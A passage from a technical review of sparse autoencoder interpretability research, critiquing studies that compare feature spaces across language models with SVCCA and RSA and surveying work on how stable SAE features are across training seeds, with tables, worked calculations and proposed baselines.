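| 24 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

The Gemma scores differ from the one-direction values by up to about 0.02, but they are closer to those than to the two-direction values. The p-values also roughly match the one-direction calculation. With one direction, about 8% of shuffled scores for Gemma's countries should reach 0.39, and the reported figure is 7%. For nature, the calculation gives 3% and the reported figure is 1%.

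The simplest explanation is that each score uses one direction from each space, and this also fits the very low random scores for whole spaces. It is an inference from the tables, and a different calculation could produce the same averages. For example, the scores could be averages of the correlations between directions of the same rank in the two spaces, without the CCA step. But averaging many correlations would make the shuffled scores vary less, and a score of 0.39 would be much rarer than 7%.

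The meaning of the score also depends on whether Lan and colleagues subtracted the mean vector before looking for the strongest direction, which they don't mention in their description of SVCCA. Features on the same topic probably point partly the same way, so without the subtraction, the strongest direction would be close to the group's average vector, and the score would measure whether the same features are typical of the group in both models. With the subtraction, the score would concern the largest difference within the group.

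### What a match along one direction can show

If this inference is right, the score of 0.83 for emotions means that two models order 24 features similarly along one line. It doesn't measure how the features are arranged in the other 22 dimensions. If the vectors were nearly perpendicular, each direction would account for about 4% of the variance. The strongest direction probably accounts for more, because related features point in similar directions, but Lan and colleagues don't report its share.

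One matching direction would also explain how countries can score 0.72 on SVCCA and only 0.10 on RSA. Suppose that the strongest direction accounts for 10% of the variance and correlates at 0.72 between the models, while the other 30 directions share the rest equally and are unrelated. The squared distances in the two spaces would then correlate at about

0.72² × 0.1²/(0.1² + 30 × 0.03²) = 0.14

RSA uses ranks, so its score would differ a little. The 10% is only an assumption, but agreement in the strongest direction alone could produce the low RSA score.

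A correlation based on so few features is also imprecise. If we treat the features as a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals in Pythia are about 0.64 to 0.92 for emotions and 0.50 to 0.85 for countries. In Gemma, the interval for countries is from just below zero to 0.70. The data therefore can't establish that emotions match better than countries, or that countries match better in Pythia than in Gemma.

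### Several features for the same word

Lan and colleagues checked whether a few words dominate the emotions group in Pythia. They counted the keywords among each feature's five top tokens:

| Keyword | Features in Pythia-70m | Features in Pythia-160m |
|---|---|---|
| free | 4 | 5 |
| pain | 4 | 4 |
| smile | 3 | 2 |
| love | 2 | 3 |
| hate | 2 | 2 |
| calm | 2 | 2 |
| sad | 2 | 1 |
| kind, shy, doubt, trust, peace, joy | 1 each | 1 each |

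The counts are similar in both models, which suggests that the pairing is good. Lan and colleagues also conclude that the high similarity doesn't come from one overrepresented word. They are right that no single word accounts for it, but only 13 of the 49 keywords appear, and more than half of those 13 have several features in at least one model.

Repeated words can raise the scores even if the models arrange different emotions in unrelated ways. Features for the same word probably lie close together, so both models would place the "pain" features near one another and away from the "free" features, and shuffling the pairs would destroy this agreement. In Pythia-70m, 19 of the 276 distances (7%) are between features for the same word. If these were the shortest distances in both spaces and the order of the rest were random, RSA would be about 0.19. The actual score is 0.46, so repetition could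 account for only part of it.

"Free" is also a poor example of an emotion, because it often means "without charge" or "not in prison". A direction that separates the "free" features from the others could be the strongest in both models. It would then contribute a lot to the SVCCA score, even though it has little to do with how the models represent emotions.

Month names have the highest RSA score, 0.76. With 32 features for 12 names, at least 28 of the 496 distances must be between features for the same month. These alone would give an RSA score of about 0.16. The rest could reflect a real arrangement, such as the circle of months that researchers have found in other models. But "May" and "March" are on the list, and Lan and colleagues seem to have intended to ignore capital letters. If the group includes features for the verb "may", the score could instead come from both models separating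 the verb from the months. A clean split into two clusters gives an RSA score of up to about 0.75, even if the distances within and between the clusters are in random order. A count of the words in this group, like the one for emotions, would show which explanation is more likely.

### Merging two topics

Son and colleagues built their own keyword lists for comparing Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B. They asked GPT-4o for three lists on each topic, kept the unambiguous words that appeared in all three, and added more specific terms from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They then merged pairs of topics to see whether the models treat several concepts alike:

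| Merged topics | Layers (2B and 9B) | SVCCA | SVCCA, shuffled | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion and time | 10 and 10 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.0 |
| Nature and people | 10 and 10 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.0 |
| Country and people | 10 and 19 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Son and colleagues call the first two combinations reasonable and the third a bad one. They suggest that the combination of country and people scores low because models are unlikely to group these topics during training.

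This explanation is weak. Countries and people often appear together in text, and it's hard to see why emotion and time would be a more natural combination. Elsewhere in the paper, Son and colleagues give calendar and emotions as an example of an unlikely combination. They seem to have decided which topics belong together after seeing the scores. The tables contain only three combinations, so almost any rule could fit them.

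The reported p-value doesn't fit the score either. If SVCCA again compares one direction, a shuffled mean of 0.13 suggests about 40 pairs. About 85% of shuffled scores should then be at least as high as the real score of 0.03, so p should be about 0.85. If p is instead the share of shuffled scores below the real one, it should be about 0.15. A real score below the shuffled mean is no evidence of similarity, but it doesn't show that the models represent the topics differently.

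The score could also be near zero because the two models have the same two strongest directions in opposite order, as may have happened in one of the Pythia comparisons. Son and colleagues write that RSA was also low for this combination, which counts against this explanation. However, they give no RSA figures for the merged groups.

Merged topics can also easily get high scores. In a group of emotion and time features, the largest difference may be between emotion and time. If this difference accounts for 62% of the variance along the strongest direction in each model, and the rest is unrelated, SVCCA is 0.62. Both models would then separate emotions from times, but the relations between individual emotions would not match. Shuffling only within each topic would control for this effect, because every emotion feature would still be paired with an emotion feature.

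### Two-word phrases

Son and colleagues also joined keywords from two lists into phrases, such as "happy child", but had the resources to test only emotion words joined with time words. Layer 6 of the 2B model scored 0.27 with layer 2 of the 9B model and 0.53 with layer 10, while shuffled pairs averaged 0.02 in both cases. In early layers, the phrases scored much higher than emotions or time alone. Son and colleagues conclude that early layers represent phrases rather than single tokens.

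Group size may be another reason for the difference. For its shuffled mean to be as low as 0.02, the phrase group needs at least about 1,000 pairs with one direction, and more with several. The merged emotion-and-time group should have only about 40 pairs, so the phrase group seems to be more than twenty times as large. That makes it more like a comparison of whole spaces. Whole early layers scored about 0.35 in the same study, so 0.27 is unremarkable.

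An SAE computes a feature's strength separately for each token, and Son and colleagues also don't explain how they match a feature with two words to put it in the phrase group. To show that early layers represent phrases, they would need features that are active on "happy child" but not on "happy" or "child" in other contexts.

### A stricter baseline

Neither of Lan and colleagues' baselines can show that a shared topic makes features more alike, because any group of well-paired features could beat them, whatever the features are about. The shuffled groups consist of wrong pairs, and in practice so do the random groups. If one draws 24 features at random from each of two 32,768-feature SAEs, the chance that a given feature's best partner is in the other group is less than one in a thousand. Even two random groups of 228 would contain only one or two such pairs.

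Gemma's countries group doesn't quite fit this account, because it passed the random-group test but failed the shuffling test, and the two should be about equally hard to pass. This may be because the random groups kept more pairs, which would make high scores rarer among them.

Lan and colleagues propose a better test but did not run it. They would pair features across the whole of both SAEs, as in the comparison of whole spaces, and then compare the topic group with random groups of the same number of well-correlated pairs. If the random groups scored as high as emotions or countries, the similarity would be common to well-correlated pairs in general, whereas much lower scores would mean that the topic matters. Lan and colleagues write that high p-values would support their view, but they presumably mean low ones, because a low p-value means that few random groups score as high as the topic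 group.

For a fair comparison, the random pairs should have the same activation correlations as the topic pairs. Keyword features may pair unusually well because they often respond to a single word. Lan and colleagues also suggest testing groups of unrelated keywords, such as one emotion, one country and one tool. These groups would still contain single-word features but would not share a topic. They should also repeat words as often as the topic groups do.

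A random baseline has overturned a result about meaning before. A 2025 ICLR paper reported that features for categories form polytopes, the higher-dimensional relatives of polygons, in a language model's representation space. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with random concepts and found the same geometry.

For RSA, one can estimate the result of the stricter test without running it. The distance between two features doesn't depend on which other features are in the group, so random groups of well-paired features should have about the same RSA score on average as the whole space. The whole-space score is at most 0.22 for the two Gemma-2 models. Son and colleagues' highest single-topic scores, between layer 14 of the 2B model and layer 19 of the 9B model, were about 0.30 for biology and 0.25 for countries. Since these are the best of several topics, a shared topic seems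 to add little in these models. The scores in Pythia are much higher, at 0.46 for emotions and 0.76 for month names, so these two groups are the best candidates for the stricter test.

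## Checks on cases where the answer is known: same model, other training data, random weights

Nobody knows in advance how similar the feature spaces of two language models should be, so there is no correct answer to compare a score like 0.70 with. Lan and colleagues therefore also ran their method on cases where the answer is roughly known. Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model should score high, and a trained model should score low against a copy with random weights.

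| Comparison | Pairs kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One Pythia-70m SAE with itself, same layer | not given | 0.99 to 1 |
| Two seeds, Pythia-70m, same layer | about 2–4% | 0.376 on average |
| Two seeds, one-layer TinyStories model | 9,930 pairs | 0.73 |
| The same, without full stops and padding | not given | 0.94 |
| 16k and 32k features, Pythia-70m | 3.5% | no trend with width |
| 32k and 64k features, Pythia-70m | 3.9% | no trend with width |
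| Different training text, Pythia-70m | 4.6% | similar at layers 1, 3 and 5, hardly at 2 and 4 |
| Trained and randomised Pythia-70m | 1% | very low |

The TinyStories scores are SVCCA scores, and the average of 0.376 presumably is too, although Lan and colleagues don't name the measure.

An SAE was bound to get a near-perfect score when compared with itself. Each feature's activations correlate perfectly with themselves, so the method pairs each feature with itself and compares two identical matrices. This is a useful check on the code, but it doesn't test how well the method pairs features when the SAEs differ.

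### Two seeds

On Pythia-70m, changing the SAE's seed alone lowered the average same-layer score from 1 to 0.376. The first layer still scored high, but comparisons between later layers showed little or no similarity.

Scores from different sets of SAEs are not on a common scale. If they were, these results would mean that Gemma-2-2B resembles Gemma-2-9B, with a score of 0.70, more than Pythia-70m resembles itself. The score of 0.3 for the two Llama models also looks like weaker evidence that the models differ, because two SAEs of a single model can score about as low.

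The other seed test used a one-layer model with 21 million parameters, trained on the children's stories in the TinyStories dataset. Its two SAEs, with 16,384 features each, scored 0.73 when several features of one SAE could share a partner in the other, and 0.80 when the roles of the two SAEs were swapped. Removing features that peak on full stops or padding raised both scores to 0.94. Removing features that peak on seven randomly chosen tokens instead left the score at 0.73, so removing features doesn't by itself explain the improvement. Random pairings scored 0.004.

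Three differences could explain why TinyStories did so much better than Pythia. First, children's stories are much less varied than web text, so the same number of tokens covers them better. The amount of training text does not explain the gap, since the TinyStories SAEs trained on about 123 million tokens (30,000 steps of 4,096) and the Pythia ones on 100 million. Second, the TinyStories model is smaller, and *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that SAEs of smaller models tend to share more features. Third, the TinyStories SAEs used ReLU with a sparsity penalty, while the Pythia ones used TopK. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found on GPT-2 that ReLU SAEs repeat more of their features from seed to seed.

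Two SAEs of the same model share a coordinate system, so one can compare their decoder vectors directly, without allowing for a rotation. When Lan and colleagues paired the TinyStories features by the cosine between their decoder vectors, the average cosine was 0.9. With 16,384 random directions in 1,024 dimensions, the closest one to a given vector would have a cosine of only about 0.12. The two SAEs had therefore learned mostly the same individual features. Their score of 0.94 is good evidence that the method gives matching feature spaces a high score, but it isn't evidence for or against analogous feature universality, because here the individual features match too.

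The cosine test also helps explain why punctuation features lower the scores. Pairing by cosine gave an SVCCA score of 0.92 and matched every feature to a different partner, which suggests that Lan and colleagues had not filtered any out. If so, the full-stop features had counterparts in similar positions that pairing by activation correlation had missed. This supports the view that the punctuation filter mostly removes pairing errors, at least in this small model. The test is somewhat circular, since it uses the decoder vectors both to pair the features and to score them, but a cosine of 0.9 is far too high to result from the search alone.

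### What the quality of an SAE does to the score

For most of the Pythia tests, Lan and colleagues trained their own SAEs on 100 million tokens, whereas the main comparison used SAEs that EleutherAI had trained on 8.2 billion. On average, only 2% to 4% of pairs survived the filters with Lan and colleagues' SAEs, compared with 20% to 30% with EleutherAI's. Comparing two different models with well-trained SAEs therefore left several times as many pairs as comparing two poorly trained SAEs from the same model.

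This was hard to detect from the usual quality measures. The home-made SAEs explained 70% to 82% of the variance in Pythia's activations, which Lan and colleagues describe as good. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) show in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE can reconstruct activations well long before its features settle. They trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the largest run. But for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features in the 5-million-token run had a strict one-to-one match in the largest run, compared with 29% in the 50-million-token run.

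Training for longer doesn't remove the problem entirely. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text for GPT-2 SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of features that almost never recur with another seed levelled off at about 8%. Pythia's low survival rate may not be due only to the number of tokens, because EleutherAI's SAEs also used different text, longer passages, and 16 active features per token instead of 32.

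The clearest evidence that SAEs can hide a similarity comes from comparing different layers of Pythia-70m. Each layer adds to the same running total, so neighbouring layers have much in common. EleutherAI's SAEs showed notable similarity between the middle and later layers, but the home-made SAEs showed almost none for some of the same pairs. A low score between two models can therefore result from a failure of the SAEs, and it is weak evidence that the models differ unless SAEs of the same quality score high within each model.

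Better training doesn't always raise the score, though. Layers 5 and 1 scored low with EleutherAI's better-trained SAEs but medium to high with the home-made ones, which suggests that something besides SAE quality affects the score. SVCCA may be part of the reason, since it seems to compare only one or a few directions, and a different SAE can change which direction is strongest.

### Other widths and other training text

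Lan and colleagues found no noticeable trend when they varied the number of features. They compared SAEs of different widths on Pythia-70m, and SAEs of Pythia-70m with wider ones of Pythia-160m. Between the two models, SVCCA was moderately high for some layers, but RSA was very low throughout.

All of these SAEs were poorly trained, so the tests could easily have missed an effect of width. If 4% of features pass the filter, the score covers only about 0.16% of the distances between features. On TinyStories, where the SAEs were much more consistent, halving the number of features to 8,192 left the filtered score at 0.94. This is better evidence that width matters little, but it comes from only one small model and two widths.

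Lan and colleagues tested the effect of training text by comparing EleutherAI's SAEs, trained on the Pile dataset, with their own, trained on the RedPajama dataset. The two sets of SAEs resembled each other at layers 1, 3 and 5 but had almost nothing in common at layers 2 and 4. Lan and colleagues suggest that SAEs depend heavily on their training text. But EleutherAI's SAEs were also trained on 82 times as much text, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the kind of text from the effect of the amount.

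A fairer test compared the RedPajama SAEs with others trained on 100 million tokens of OpenWebText, and again only some layers matched. The difference in text may not explain the mismatches, because two SAEs trained on the same text with different seeds also match at only some layers. Isolating the effect of the text would require training SAEs with several seeds on each collection and checking whether those trained on the same text agree more than those trained on different text.

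There is also no obvious reason why training text should matter at layers 2 and 4 but not at 1, 3 and 5. The pattern could again result from which direction SVCCA happens to compare. Lan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the feature spaces appear highly similar despite differences between individual features. That conclusion is too strong, because two of the five layers barely match.

### Interpretable features in untrained models

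If two models are given the same text, their SAEs could have similar features because of the text alone. The most direct way to test this is to train SAEs on models with random weights. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) did this with a one-layer Transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and automatic ratings of the features clearly separated the trained model from the random one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, and found that the ratings did not clearly separate trained from random versions of the larger models.

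They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with all weights replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the originals
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) left in place
- the model as it was before training began
- a control that gives a token a new random vector every time it appears

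For each SAE, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote explanations of 100 features. It then used each explanation to try to distinguish passages where the marked tokens activated the feature from passages where they didn't. In Pythia-6.9b, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and randomised models was wider in small models such as Pythia-70m.

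The features of the trained and randomised models differed more than their interpretability scores did. In the randomised models, most features responded to only one or a few tokens. For example, a feature in layer 20 of one random model responded most strongly to "Stark", whether in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" or "Tony Stark". In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens than those in earlier layers, but this did not happen in the random models. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that average interpretability scores can fail to show when SAEs find more in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing more in them.

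Multiplying by random weights can preserve features. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The same few features are active with the same strengths but in new directions, so an SAE could still find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small simulations that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which of the two effects matters more.

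Multiplying vectors by a large random matrix roughly preserves the angles between them. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between two perpendicular vectors typically changes by only about 0.04, and vectors that point in clearly similar directions still do afterwards. Transformers also contain nonlinear steps, but the argument suggests that a model with random weights can inherit some of the arrangement of its embeddings, which matters when comparing feature spaces.

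### Trained against randomised Pythia

Lan and colleagues tested whether the sparsity of text alone could explain the similarity by comparing SAEs of the trained Pythia-70m with SAEs of a randomised copy. Both sets had 32,768 features and were trained on 100 million tokens, and the random model's SAEs explained nearly as much variance on average (71%, compared with 75%). SVCCA and RSA scores between the two sets were very low, even for corresponding layers. Lan and colleagues conclude that their method detects structure the model has learned, and not just the sparsity of text.

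The copy was not fully random because it kept the trained embeddings. Sharing these embeddings should have made the two models more alike, so a high score would have been hard to interpret, but a low one is, if anything, more convincing.

The poor quality of the SAEs is a more serious problem. Only 1% of pairs remained, or about 330 features, and the tests on a single model showed that a low score from such SAEs is weak evidence. The difference from the trained model still needs explaining, since SAEs trained in the same way on that model kept more pairs and averaged 0.376 across seeds, but that average comes from comparing a model with itself. When Lan and colleagues compared Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m using similarly trained SAEs, RSA was also very low, so by that measure the random copy was hard to distinguish from another trained model.

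The text used for pairing may also have been too short. It contained 40,000 tokens, fewer than the roughly 50,000 in Pythia's vocabulary, and common words take up much of any text. A feature that responds only to "papers" can't be paired if "papers" never appears. This would affect the random model most, because many of its features respond to a single token. It could help explain why so few pairs remained even though both models had the same embeddings.

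### Comparing random models with each other

Text alone might give two models a high score even if neither has learned anything. Comparing two random models with each other would test this directly, but Lan and colleagues don't report such a comparison. Their result counts against the idea that text imposes the same arrangement on every network, trained or not. However, random networks could share an arrangement that training replaces with another, in which case two random models would score high even though a trained model and a random one would score low.

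SAEs trained on two models with random weights could plausibly learn similar feature spaces, because attention mixes earlier tokens into each activation even when the weights are random. "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" tend to follow similar words, so their activations would contain similar mixtures in any random model, and SAEs might give their features similar directions. A clean test would need separately randomised embeddings for each model. If the models shared trained embeddings, they could score high simply because both preserve the arrangement of those vectors.

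One pair of random models would not be enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes running a method on a whole family of randomised models and computing

p = (1 + number of random scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of random scores)

With only one random score, the p-value can't fall below 0.5. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random scores, all lower than the real score. For feature spaces, each random score would come from a pair of models with random weights, with SAEs trained on them and features paired and filtered in the same way as for the trained pair.

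*PhysSAE* (2026) uses such a baseline for small networks that solve physics equations. For each equation, the baseline consists of five untrained networks and at least 15 networks trained on other equations, each with its own SAE. A result counts only if it is higher than 95% of the results from these networks. The paper rejects shuffling as a baseline because it destroys the smoothness of the data, so every smooth quantity passes easily. Lan and colleagues' random pairings have a similar weakness, since they destroy any relation that untrained models would share.

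One can also randomise the SAE instead of the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a version with random decoder vectors that stay fixed while the encoder learns. If two models with such SAEs got a high similarity score, it would have to come from the models' activations, which determine what each random direction is useful for, and from the pairing, rather than from directions that the SAEs had learned.

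### The random GPT-2 control

Gerasimov and colleagues used much better-trained SAEs, each trained on 1 billion tokens, to test whether the same features reappear when the seed changes. They count a feature as reappearing in another SAE if one of that SAE's decoder vectors has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. All runs use the same activations in the same order, so only the SAEs' starting weights differ.

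In layer 7 of the trained GPT-2, about 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the stable share fell sharply and unstable features dominated. This held over a wide range of cosine thresholds, not just the chosen 0.7. Automatic explanations of the random model's features could still score high, consistent with what Heap and colleagues found.

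Features for single words don't reappear across seeds, even though every SAE is trained on the same words. One possible reason is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs have only 16,384 features, so many tokens must share a feature. Related words can share one in a trained model, but in a random model no two words are much more alike than any others, so each seed may group them differently.

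This control is stronger than the one on Pythia because it compares SAEs trained on a random model with each other. It shows that text and SAE training alone are not enough to make the same features return, at least for this type of SAE on GPT-2. But each comparison uses SAEs from only one model, and the test matches features one at a time. Two random models could still arrange their paired features similarly even if few individual features return from seed to seed. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features in the trained GPT-2 lie in a subspace that does return, but they don't report the same test for the random GPT-2.

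The choice of random model could also matter. Gerasimov and colleagues used GPT-2 at initialisation, when its weights can have a very different scale from those of the trained model. In experiments by Heap and colleagues, models randomised at the trained scale resembled trained models more closely than newly initialised models did. Models randomised at the trained scale would therefore be a harder test for the stability measure and a better baseline for comparing feature spaces.

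## Different features, same subspaces: SAEs trained from different seeds

Many SAE features have no counterpart even in a second SAE of the same model, so a feature that is missing from another model's SAE may not reflect a difference between the models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

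### How many features two seeds share

Paulo and Belrose use a strict rule to decide which features two SAEs share. They pair the features one-to-one so that the average cosine between paired decoder vectors is as high as possible, then do the same with the encoder vectors, which are the rows of the encoder matrix. A feature counts as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

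Two SAEs trained from different seeds on a feed-forward layer in Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features each, shared 42% of their features. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of one SAE's features were missing from all eight others. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each of the others, only 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%, would be missing from all eight. So features differ widely in how often they recur, from nearly every time to almost never.

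Many features without a close match are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test. The feature it was paired with, at a cosine similarity of about 0.1, responds to characters inside longer words. Each SAE therefore lacks some interpretable features that an SAE trained from another seed learns.

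A cutoff of 0.7 can also make two SAEs look more different than they are. In the 5-million-token SAE that Ghosh and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features had a strict match in the largest run, but 67% had the same partner whether they were paired by encoder or decoder vectors. The average cosine between paired decoder vectors was 0.45, while the best of 16,384 random directions would reach only about 0.08. But features with a moderate cosine can still differ in meaning. In one pair with an alignment between 0.4 and 0.6, one feature responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

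### ReLU and TopK

Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs share more features across seeds than TopK SAEs do, even with the same number of features active per token. They suggest that TopK's sudden jumps, when one feature displaces another from the top K, give training more places to get stuck.

Gerasimov and colleagues found the same difference on layer 7 of GPT-2. As before, stable features recur in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable ones in at most 5%:

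| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The ReLU SAEs are more stable but reconstruct the activations less well. Worse reconstruction doesn't fully explain their stability. The second ReLU SAE and the first TopK SAE explain almost the same variance, but the TopK SAE has about nine times as many unstable features.

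Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report the opposite ranking. They trained seven types of SAE on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, paired the features of different seeds one-to-one, and averaged the cosines over all pairs. TopK SAEs were among the most consistent, with an average of about 0.80. Standard ReLU SAEs did worse, partly because many of their features hardly ever fired, which lowered the average. Gerasimov and colleagues added a training term that revives such features, so the disagreement may come from how each group trained its ReLU SAEs.

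### Ninety-six SAEs of one layer

For their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. Their matching rule requires only a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, and under it the average feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs.

This average is also the share of features that a typical SAE has in common with another, so one can compare it with the 30% and 42% that Paulo and Belrose found. The gap is large, but Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to match, used wider SAEs, and studied feed-forward layers instead of the residual stream. Pairing features one-to-one does not explain the gap, because Gerasimov and colleagues obtained almost the same set of matched features that way.

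About 8% of features stay unstable even after 10 billion tokens of training. The directions of these features have something in common from one seed to the next, which makes them harder to dismiss as noise.

### A subspace that comes back

To find out how many dimensions the unstable features occupy, Gerasimov and colleagues used effective rank. They put a group's decoder vectors into a matrix and compute its singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, which measure how strongly the group extends along each of its main directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂, …, and

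effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

If the group extends equally in five directions and not at all in any other, its effective rank is 5. If it has two singular values, 3 and 1, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25 and the effective rank is about 1.75, because the weaker direction counts for less than a full dimension.

GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions. In samples of equal size, the effective rank was 0.59 to 0.65 of this width for unstable features (about 450 to 500 dimensions) and 0.80 to 0.81 for stable ones (about 620). Even 768 random directions would have an effective rank of only about 0.80 of the width, so the stable features could be spread across the whole space. The unstable features seem more confined, but 450 dimensions is still a large subspace.

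The researchers then tested whether the subspace is the same for every seed. They took the r strongest directions of the unstable features in one SAE, projected another SAE's unstable features onto them, and measured how much of the squared length remained:

share captured = ‖P X‖² / ‖X‖²

Here the columns of X are the second SAE's decoder vectors, and P is the projection onto the first SAE's r directions. The directions from one seed captured both stable and unstable features of other seeds well. A random subspace would capture r/768 on average, or 59% for 451 dimensions, so the result is most informative when r is small.

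Gerasimov and colleagues found clearer evidence by training a classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder vectors in one SAE. It worked almost as well on another SAE. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable features it finds with the share of features it labels unstable that really are, reached about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for calling every feature unstable. The unstable features must therefore lie in a similar region in each SAE, even though their individual directions change.

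### Why a plane can return without its axes

Gerasimov and colleagues think that the SAEs often learn different sets of directions for the same subspace. This can happen even in a plane, where an SAE needs at least three directions to reach every point because feature strengths can't be negative. Suppose SAE A has features at 0°, 120° and 240°, and SAE B has features at 60°, 180° and 300°. To reconstruct the point at 90° and distance 1 from the origin, A uses its 0° feature with strength 0.58 and its 120° feature with strength 1.15, while B uses its 180° feature with strength 0.58 and its 60° feature with strength 1.15. Both reconstructions are exact, and either SAE can reconstruct any other point in the plane with at most two features.

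A and B therefore have the same reconstruction loss. Every feature in A is 60° from the nearest one in B, a cosine of 0.5, so none recurs under the 0.7 rule, even though the two sets span the same plane.

This example also suggests why ReLU SAEs are more stable. If many activations lie at 60°, B needs one feature with strength 1, while A needs two, each with strength 1. The ReLU penalty adds up strengths, so it is twice as high for A and pushes training towards B. In a TopK SAE, using a second feature doesn't increase the loss as long as one of the K slots is free. This would also explain why instability rises with K in the table.

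Gerasimov and colleagues built a larger version of the problem with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty point in generic directions, and the other 20 lie in one plane. Each artificial activation is the sum of eight randomly chosen features of equal strength. In about half of these sums, at least two of the chosen features lie in the plane. Those features add up to a single point in the plane, which other pairs of directions could also produce.

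TopK SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly with every seed. The 20 features in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time and matched the known directions less well. The features learned for the plane group had a lower effective rank than the others, and the subspaces they spanned in different SAEs were clearly more similar than random subspaces.

However, turning the axes can't fully explain the 25%. Features count as recurring if their cosine is at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 45.6°. If an SAE had four evenly spaced features in the plane, every direction there would be within 45° of one of them, so it would count as recurring. The SAEs must have very few features in the plane, or features that point partly out of it. Turning the axes is a more plausible explanation in the roughly 450 dimensions found in GPT-2, where even the closest of 1,600 random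 directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.16 with a given feature.

The data sometimes still contain information about the original axes. When a sum includes just one feature from the plane, subtracting the generic features leaves that feature's direction. Gerasimov and colleagues clustered these remainders and recovered part of the missing group. They needed to know the number of hidden features in advance, so this is a diagnostic and not a practical training method. But it shows that an SAE can miss directions that another method can recover from the same data.

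### How much the unstable features matter

Removing unstable features from the GPT-2 SAEs changed the rebuilt activations very little. Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions when it ran on the rebuilt activations.

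Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance with another method in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* They ranked features by average squared strength, grouped them, and measured how much each group contributed to the difference between seeds. In SAEs of GPT-2, Pythia-160M and a small TinyStories model, the weakest features, which together made up 10% of the total squared strength, accounted for 28% to 40% of the difference. The strongest features, which made up half the total, accounted for only 16% to 29%.

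Unstable features in GPT-2 concern spelling more often than stable ones do. Among features with good automatic explanations, the word "substring" appears in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% for stable ones. A typical unstable feature responds to words that start with "Tro", while a typical stable feature responds to "no longer" and similar phrases.

Some unstable features evidently still help reduce the reconstruction loss. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of many SAEs, built a new SAE from those that recurred most often, and trained it briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, but some of its features drifted towards less reproducible directions during this training.

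### Crowded features come back more often

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that more crowded features were more stable across seeds. They had expected crowding to make features that share a small subspace less stable. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on layer 3 of Pythia-70m, using three seeds, and called a feature stable if it recurred in both other SAEs. They measured crowding as the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder vector and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE.

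A randomly chosen stable feature was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one about 82% of the time. Firing frequency was a much weaker predictor, at 61%. In GPT-2, crowding was again the best single predictor, but it was right only 70% of the time.

Crowding could produce false matches, because a feature in a dense region is more likely to have some vector within the 0.7 limit by chance. Lim and colleagues checked for this by running text through the SAEs. The strengths of matched stable features had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a median correlation of at most 0.03. The correlation for matched features was higher among the most crowded features (0.95) than among the most isolated (0.87).

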